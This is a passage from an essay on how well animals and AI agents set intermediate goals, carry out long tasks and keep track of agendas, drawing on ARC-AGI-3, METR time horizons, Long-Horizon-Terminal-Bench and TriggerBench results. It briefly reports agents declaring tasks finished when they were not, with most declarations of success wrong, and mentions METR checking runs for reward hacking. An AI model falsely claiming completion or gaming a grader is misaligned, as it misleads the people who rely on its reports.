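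The strongest results are therefore the early ones. Four crows passed the first problem with five errors or fewer, and one of them, Saturn, got all 20 trials right, though it later failed the mixed problem. Gradual learning can't easily explain a perfect score. The experimenters supplied the tools and the meat, but Saturn seems to have worked out that the stone was worth getting. The time scale was short, with at most 15 seconds between the end of the inspection and the crow picking up the first tool.

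A follow-up, *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, makes it less likely that a fixed preference for one tool explains the behavior. Three of the four crows in its main tests chose different objects depending on which apparatus they had seen someone set up. Five other crows never got past the initial training.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

LeCun doubts that language models can set intermediate goals. In a 2022 proposal for a different kind of AI system, he argued that detailed predictions are only reliable over short periods, so a long plan needs a second, less detailed level of prediction. He thinks language models have no such level because they produce one token at a time. If that were entirely true, a language model would not choose an endpoint first and then look for words that lead to it.

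In at least one case, a model chose how a line would end before writing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and identified patterns that correspond to particular words. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

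That might have been a side effect with no influence on the line, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The earlier words in the line also changed to suit the new ending. This resembles the permit test, since the model changed its steps when the goal changed. The model also chose "rabbit" itself, since the user asked for a rhyme without specifying the word.

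But the model looked only a few words ahead, and not all models have this ability. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied a similar analysis to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, and found that it improvised on the same poetry task. On programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the tasks were similar. The rhyme result shows that next-token prediction doesn't make looking ahead impossible, but it gives no reason to think that a model holds a goal internally for an hour. Agents mostly write down goals they need to keep that long.

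### The Pokémon runs

In 2025 several people had language models play the early Pokémon games, often on a public livestream. The games take a person a couple of dozen hours to finish and involve many intermediate goals. For example, a player might need to get past a guard to reach a city, and need a drink to get past the guard.

Claude's and Gemini's results in Pokémon can't be compared as measures of the models, because the two systems had very different amounts of help. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screen image, a way to press buttons and a place to keep notes, and in February 2025 reported that it had won three of the eight badges a player needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, in a project by an independent engineer. It also received a text description of the map taken from the game's memory, and it could call on separate copies of the model specialised in finding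 paths and solving boulder puzzles. Its first run took 813 hours, during which the harness (the software connecting the model to the game) was changed. A second run with a fixed harness took 406 hours.

The larger difficulty is that the internet is full of Pokémon walkthroughs, so a model may remember intermediate goals instead of setting them itself. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes an example from Pokémon Blue, where a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, the guard wants tea. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea, which does not exist in the version it was playing. It pursued an intermediate goal persistently, but it had remembered that goal from another game. For the second run, the engineer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew, though an instruction cannot remove the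 knowledge.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red. This is progress in getting through a long game, but it is weak evidence that the model found its own intermediate goals, because FireRed has as many walkthroughs as the original.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the walkthrough problem by using games that nobody has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released it in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of controls. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as keys. The designers also checked that the games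 differed from one another by testing whether a program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both games. There are 25 public games and another 110 that the foundation has not released.

The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities that the games test. Each game has a fixed way to win, which the designer chose and the player has to discover, so the foundation overstated this ability when it originally described it as choosing targets from an agent's "own intrinsic drive". The first level is a tutorial so easy that random button presses sometimes complete it, and completing it shows the player an example of winning. The later levels combine several rules learned earlier, and there the player also has to work out intermediate goals.

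The scoring punishes aimless wandering. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, the score for a game in which the agent completes the first *k* of *L* levels is

*score = Σ l × min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / Σ l*

where the upper sum covers the completed levels, the lower sum covers all of them, *h_l* is the number of actions a typical person needs on level *l*, and *a_l* is the number the agent used. The score cannot exceed the share of the weight that belongs to completed levels. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes three levels at human speed gets 6/21, or 29%. An agent that completes all six but takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%.

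Scores rose very quickly. The figures below are for games that model developers had not seen. The March and July figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
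|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The provider's features also preserve its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these features, GPT-6 Astra's score at the "low" reasoning setting rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning.

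Much of the early failure was therefore a failure of memory. An agent that forgets why it moved a block will have trouble using the block later, even if it had a good reason. The memory features do not contain the rules of any game or suggest what to aim for, so the intermediate goals in these runs must have come from the model. (How to divide the credit between a model and its harness is a wider question.)

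GPT-6 Astra's notes show its intermediate goals more directly. In one game it recorded a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. Extending the first mechanism only to shorten it again makes sense if the longer position helps with the move in between. That is an intermediate goal in the strict sense, and nobody gave it to the model. ARC Prize picked out this single example for its analysis, but the efficiency figures suggest that it was not a fluke. At its highest reasoning setting, with the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that found the right intermediate states by chance would need far more actions than a person.

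These results also count against LeCun's claim that a language model has nothing to search through. In a harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own model of a maze game, added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. The Schema harness instructs models to work this way, and it reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. In both cases, a language model wrote what LeCun calls a world model and then searched it for a plan. LeCun could answer that a grid of coloured cells is much easier to describe in a program than a kitchen is.

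Smaller systems can also set intermediate goals. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran an open-source model on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent, which was not trained on the test games, tries short bursts of actions, then keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out.

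ARC Prize points out that these games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules. Nothing happens until the player acts, and a person can finish most of them within minutes. The games show that current systems can find intermediate goals in an unfamiliar setting. In some ways this is more than the crows had to do in their experiments, since they already knew what every tool was for.

### Credit for partial progress

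Real work takes longer, and its goals are less clearly defined. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computer tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or rebuilding a piece of scientific software. An automatic grader gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1 and checked progress every half hour. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 0.69 and essentially solved 37 of the tasks. The newer models that lead ARC-AGI-3 were not in the comparison.

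On the rebuilding tasks, pass-or-fail scoring gives no credit for a lot of useful work. An agent sees how a finished program behaves in six situations and has to write a program that behaves the same way, including in three situations it hasn't seen. Across all models, the average score on 30 such tasks was 0.221 when only complete success counted and 0.653 with partial credit.

The partial credit doesn't measure how many intermediate goals the agents set, because the researchers defined the stages that earn credit and the agent sees only the task instructions. It may reach a stage while trying to do something else, or follow a sensible route that earns little until the end. In some tasks, much of the division into smaller problems has also been done for the agent, as when it advises on a company takeover in 38 stages. Other tasks leave far more for the agent to decide. In one, it has to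 rewrite three whole software libraries without any ready-made tests, so it must work out what to build first and how to tell whether it works. Success on that task would be much stronger evidence that an agent can find intermediate goals than success on the takeover, but the overall score combines the two.

The results do show a weakness in recognising when a goal has been reached. GPT-6 Astra typically declared a task finished after just seven minutes. The harness checks each declaration and sends the agent back to work if it is wrong. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra declared success 24 times on average. Across all the models, 92% of declarations of success came from attempts that never passed. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a failing agent can declare success repeatedly while a successful one needs to do so only once. Even so, an agent that wrongly concludes it has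 finished has no reason to look for the next intermediate goal, and it would have stopped without the harness's correction.

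## Carrying out long tasks, and measuring their length

An agent with a good plan can still fail by carrying it out badly. Someone moving house might plan every step correctly and then copy the wrong date onto the permit application. Planning and execution therefore need separate tests. Execution matters more in longer tasks because there are more chances to make a mistake.

### How errors add up

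Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then

*P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^n*

At 99% per step, an agent completes a task of 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
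|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. For the same reason, a small error rate per step can look like a total inability to do a long task. When the Apple team gave models the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. A solver that gets 98.3% of moves right has an even chance of making a mistake by move 40, and would complete all 255 moves correctly about once in 80 attempts.

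A constant error rate doesn't fully fit those results. The same solver would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only 59% of the time, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that size. The models probably made more errors per move on the larger puzzles.

The formula also assumes that every mistake is final. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, the probability of success becomes

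*P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n*

With *p* at 99% and *r* at 90%, the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Accuracy on single steps then no longer predicts how far an agent will get, and an agent that checks its work can get further than one that makes fewer mistakes but doesn't check. Testing the finished result also helps, since an agent that succeeds 37% of the time, can tell when it has failed and can start again will succeed within three attempts about 75% of the time.

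Repairing mistakes works well in programming, where a failed test shows that something is wrong and the agent can restore an earlier version. It works less well after an action that can't be undone, such as posting the keys through the letterbox when moving house. Repair also requires the agent to compare what has happened with what should have happened, which is part of monitoring an agenda.

### Execution with the plan supplied

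*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn, the researchers name some of the words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because the model has all the knowledge it needs and is told what to do next, any mistake is one of execution.

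Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep a running total. Small models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers filled the earlier part of the conversation with wrong totals, and the models then made more new mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It also affected larger models, but mostly did not affect reasoning models. GPT-5, for example, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response. Self-conditioning matters for agents because their own errors stay in the context window unless the harness removes them.

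A step can become harder because it belongs to a longer task, even when there were no earlier mistakes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave models a starting number and two lists, and told them to multiply by the next number in the first list, add the next number in the second, and repeat. Each 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a shorter one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed.

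The formula would have greatly overestimated the model's success on the long task. A success rate of 87% over 24 steps implies about 76% over 48, but Zhao's figures imply that the actual rate was at most 22%. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

The main cause was the length of the lists. In one of the experiments, lengthening them lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points, though the model still had to report only 24 results. Asking for all 48 results lowered it by a further 1.3 points. The models in these experiments are small, and larger ones may handle long lists better. But an agent that can carry out each part of a plan separately may still fail at the whole plan, even if it doesn't lose track of the goal.

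### How METR measures task length

Steps are an awkward unit for real work, since nobody can say how many steps it takes to repair a program. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by the time it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

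METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

Next, an agent attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a pass without really doing the task. METR fits a logistic curve to the scores, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

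*log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t*

Here *P* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people *t* minutes, *α* is higher for more capable agents, and *β* sets how much success falls each time the length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is *2^(α/β)* minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A curve through those two points predicts about 36% success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon.

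The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task within an hour or two. An agent could also run for a week and achieve nothing. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might finish it sooner.

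The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one without talking to each other. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

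The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, extended the idea of a constant error rate to METR's data. He replaced steps with minutes of human working time and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. It would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

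*P(t) = 2^(−t/h)*

An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. An agent would complete 80% of tasks of length *t = h × log₂(1/0.8)*, or *0.32h*, where *h* is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent.

The measured ratios are lower than Ord's model predicts. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, or 0.18 of its 50% horizon, while the model predicts 44 minutes. For o3, an OpenAI model released a few months earlier, the measured 80% horizon is 20 minutes and the 50% horizon is 1 hour 32 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Success falls off more gradually than it would with a constant half-life, so these agents are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizons, and more successful on very long ones.

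One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because by then it has understood the problem. According to Zhao, Ord adopted this view in 2026, writing that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

But the curve can flatten even if the risk of failure doesn't fall during any task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on one kind of task and eight hours on another, with the two kinds equally common at every length. Its overall success rate would then fall by 29% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but by only 9% between seven-hour and eight-hour tasks, because nearly all the remaining successes would come from the easier kind. More generally, Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as with GPT-5 and o3, failure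 rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task can all produce exactly the same curve.

Repeated attempts provide more evidence about whether the failure rate changes during a task. At a constant failure rate, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as completing four hours of the same kind of work, so the horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter of the horizon for one. An analysis of METR's runs, cited by Zhao, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this means that agents become *more* likely to fail as a task goes on. However, the model assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a complete short task, an assumption that failed in the experiments with lists. METR's data therefore can't show whether the failure rate rises or falls.

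*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential decay curve and a logistic curve to AI results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require programming. The two curves gave horizons of roughly similar size, so the choice of curve matters less for a rough measurement than for explaining why agents fail.

The consistency of results across repeated runs is more informative about why systems fail. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed. About 60% would have done so if the runs had been independent and had the success rates predicted by the type of curve METR uses.

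An agent that failed mainly through random slips, or by occasionally losing track of what it was doing, would succeed more often on a second attempt. Consistent failure suggests that the agent can't do something the task requires. That could be writing difficult code or keeping track of many unfinished items, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### From four minutes to a working week

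The horizons have grown quickly.

| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer set of tasks) | 2026 | about a working week |

METR estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. That January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) soon described the benchmark as nearly saturated, and gave the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above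 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

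Forecasts made at the start of the year were too low. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Cotra also notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. Growth on software tasks with a checkable answer has so far sped up instead of levelling off, which counts against the argument's third premise.

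### Work that needs judgment

Progress looks less impressive on work that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

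Models have still improved at evaluation design. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and it rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But those labels are too coarse to calculate a doubling time from, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

The gap probably comes partly from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check a proof or test code, but less well when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was worth pursuing. A gap that comes from training could shrink if developers find a way to reward good judgment.

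The evaluation-design task comes closer than debugging to testing whether an agent can judge what is worth working on, which Jaeger considers essential, because a useful evaluation has to address an important question that existing tests don't answer. An agent can lack this judgment and still be very good at keeping track of work chosen by others. It can also fail the task for reasons other than poor judgment, such as knowing too little about what METR's researchers need.

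### Rechecking the numbers

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, then compared this with how long the task took people. The relationship was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly any harder for AI than a two-minute one.

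Equal jumps in the horizon therefore don't always represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The revised curves also predicted success better on tasks the researchers had held back. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction matters more for early models than for recent ones.

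Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each system's overall ability, without converting them into human time, the points nearly matched METR's chart. METR may be measuring general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its figures can't be taken as literal times. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty could level off again, or rise more steeply, among longer tasks. The November update relies on those longer tasks, so its estimate of a working week needs the same check.

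The human timings are also uncertain. In most cases METR treats the time for a task as exact, although it comes from a few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to account for this uncertainty. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because successful times alone make a task look quicker than it is for a typical professional. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

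The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes all the horizons too long by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which might change the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias. Those professionals' faster times would make the longest tasks, and therefore the newest models' horizons, look shorter than they are.

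### Real work at OpenAI and Google

The strongest challenge to the time horizon comes from AI companies' own use of their agents. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on the work its researchers give to agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and Google included similar figures in the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam (2026) compared both with METR-style estimates at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

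The gap is larger still against the best model available on 1 September 2026. Naam puts the METR-style estimate for that model at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Part of the gap may come from how Naam estimated the models' 80% horizons. METR had not measured them for all these models, so Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Some of the tasks that employees gave to agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of the tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

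The results also varied greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Their 50% horizon must therefore be around two or three hours, and the 80% horizon of about 12 minutes would be less than a tenth of that. Mixing tasks of very different difficulty produces this kind of low ratio. The 80% figure therefore understates how long a job the agents can do, though it's a fair warning to anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised on whatever work comes up.

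Agents did better at checking a training run than at a well-defined piece of programming. Checking a run means watching events and noticing when something needs attention, which is a simple part of monitoring an agenda, so the result suggests that an inability to monitor is not their main weakness. However, someone had told the agents what to watch, and they did not have many other commitments to track at the same time.

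Even allowing for the problems with Naam's comparison, agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and warns that most jobs are messier. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

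OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because an agent that can complete a three-day task may still fail at it most of the time. The claim also covers only well-defined tasks. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

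### One long task and many open ones

Success on long tasks is evidence against the broadest version of the claim that AI systems lose track of what they're doing. Suppose a week-long task takes 1,000 actions. An agent that got 99% of them right and never repaired a mistake would complete the task about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that completes half of such tasks must make very few mistakes or catch nearly all of them. Debugging a large program also leaves the agent with tasks to return to, such as a fix that has to wait for another fix, or a test that it switched off and must switch back on. An agent that regularly finishes this kind of work must be keeping track of those tasks, whether in its context window or in a file.

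But METR's definition of a task leaves out much of what makes an agenda hard to manage. On the mover's list for 20 June, the meter reading, the change of address and the tax return are almost unrelated. METR would count them as three short tasks, just as it counts 1,000 maths problems as 1,000 short tasks. An agent could complete each item when given it separately and still miss two of the three deadlines when managing them together. Simulated workdays, in which new requests arrive while the agent is busy, more directly test how well it manages an agenda.

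The horizon reveals even less about long-term strategy, because someone else has already decided that the task is worth a week. An agent can spend that week repairing a program without considering whether replacing it would save more time next year. Business simulations come closer to testing how an agent trades present gains against later ones, since an agent that spends all its money on stock today may be unable to pay its bills next month.

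## Keeping track of an agenda

An adult can do everything on the mover's list for 20 June without help, whether reading a meter, changing an address, getting a flat ready for inspection or filing a tax return. The list is hard to manage because the mover has to wait for a different event before doing each task, and nobody announces when that event has happened.

### The four acts

Agenda-monitoring breaks down into four acts, and a person can be good at some of them and bad at others.

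| Act | What the mover does | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holding several commitments open | Keeps the tax return in view during a week of packing | The deadline passes unnoticed |
| Noticing that the moment for one has come | Reads the meter on the way out | Walks past the meter |
| Returning after an interruption | Goes back to a half-written inventory after a phone call | The inventory stays half written |
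| Dropping or reordering goals when facts change | Changes the parking permit when the van moves to Monday | Keeps the permit for Saturday |

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related division from psychology, in which a person forms an intention, retains it, recognises when to start and carries it out. These stages describe a single intention, whereas an agenda contains many that compete for time on the same day.

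Keeping track of an agenda is different from recalling it. Someone who asks the mover "What do you still have to do?" has already supplied the reminder, so the mover only has to list the tasks. At the front door, the mover has to remember them without being asked. Concentrating on the current task is also a different ability, and it can even get in the way, since a mover who concentrates fully on packing is more likely to forget the tax return. Obeying instructions isn't enough either. An obedient helper reads the meter when told to, but may also turn up on Saturday because nobody cancelled the original request.

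### Why commitments should resist change

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explained that people need commitments because they have limited time to think and can't work out the best course of action at every moment. An intention settles a question, so after deciding to hire a van, the mover stops comparing vans with trains, starts looking for a van and turns down invitations for moving day. A desire doesn't have these effects, since someone can keep wanting both to go to a wedding and to move house on the same day.

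Bratman's intentions therefore resist reconsideration, though not completely. The mover shouldn't reconsider the choice of transport after seeing an advertisement for cheap train tickets, but should if the removal firm goes bankrupt. How much resistance is best depends on the circumstances. In a 1991 computer experiment, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared simulated agents that finished each plan before reconsidering with agents that reconsidered after every step. The agents that finished their plans scored better than the others in a slowly changing world but worse in a fast-changing one.

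An agent can thus fail by holding on to a goal too long or giving it up too easily. A test that penalises only one of these errors will favour agents that make the other.

### Knowing a rule and not acting on it

*Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996), by the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues, describes what Duncan calls goal neglect, the failure to act on an instruction despite remembering it. People saw pairs of letters and digits side by side and had to read out only the letters on one side. Late in each trial, a plus sign meant that they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign, although they could explain afterwards what it meant. Goal neglect was common among people with frontal lobe damage and also occurred in healthy people, mostly those with low scores on tests of general intelligence.

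In a 2008 follow-up, his group found that longer and more complicated instructions led people to neglect part of the task, even when the extra rules didn't apply to the trials in progress. Making another part of the task more demanding did not have this effect. Longer lists had a similar effect on Zhao's small language models, which made more mistakes on early steps.

Goal neglect is useful for judging AI systems because it shows that an agent can fail to act on one goal and still have goals in general. Duncan's participants, for example, had ordinary human minds and pursued other goals all day.

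### What chimpanzees and rats remember to do

In *Prospective memory in a language-trained chimpanzee*, Michael Beran and colleagues (2012) tested Panzee, who had learned to use abstract symbols as names for foods. Panzee chose which of two foods she wanted first. The experimenters scattered that food around an outdoor yard and kept the other indoors for 30 minutes. The yard also contained tokens with symbols, and Panzee could get the indoor food only by bringing in the token that named it. After foraging, she consistently came back with the right token, and she rarely brought one when there was no food indoors.

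The trials without indoor food show that Panzee wasn't just in the habit of collecting tokens. But the sight of a token could have reminded her of the food, so the experiment is good evidence that she noticed when to act and weaker evidence that she kept the task in mind while she foraged. The experiment also tested only one animal, which had years of unusual training.

People often get slightly worse at what they are doing when an intention comes to mind, and Jonathon Crystal's laboratory looked for the same effect in rats. In *Prospective memory in the rat* (2012), Wilson and Crystal trained rats for 90 minutes a day to judge whether a time interval was short or long. Half of the rats received a meal straight after the session. These rats' judgments became less precise as mealtime approached, but the other rats' judgments did not. The laboratory later found a similar effect when an event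 signalled the meal.

Wilson and Crystal argue that neither tiredness nor competing responses explain the decline. But a hungry rat that expects food may become distracted without intending to do anything. The rats had no task to remember, since they only had to eat when the food arrived.

Both experiments involve one future event, and neither required an animal to keep track of several commitments or to cancel one when circumstances changed. The argument's first premise, that many animals monitor an agenda, therefore has some support when the agenda is a single errand, but much less when it resembles the mover's list.

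### Reminders that nobody asks for

Language models also recall facts better than they act on them. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which the user mentions a fact early on, such as having put a cello in the boot of a taxi, and then moves on to other subjects. When the user later writes that they have arrived, the model should remind them about the cello.

When asked directly about the same facts, leading models answered about 98% of the questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but they gave fewer unprompted reminders as the conversations grew longer. So the models still had access to the facts when they failed to use them.

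In some conversations, the user makes another request at the crucial moment. In others, the model should not mention the problem because the user has already dealt with it or the facts have changed so that it no longer arises. The table gives the percentage of correct responses in the shorter conversations.

| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
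| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |

GPT-4o often failed to notice that the moment had come, especially when it had another request to handle. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 noticed nearly every time, but with or without reasoning it had trouble dropping a concern that no longer applied. A habit of giving reminders would produce the same pattern, and would be reasonable in an assistant, because a needless warning is much less of a problem for the user than a lost cello.

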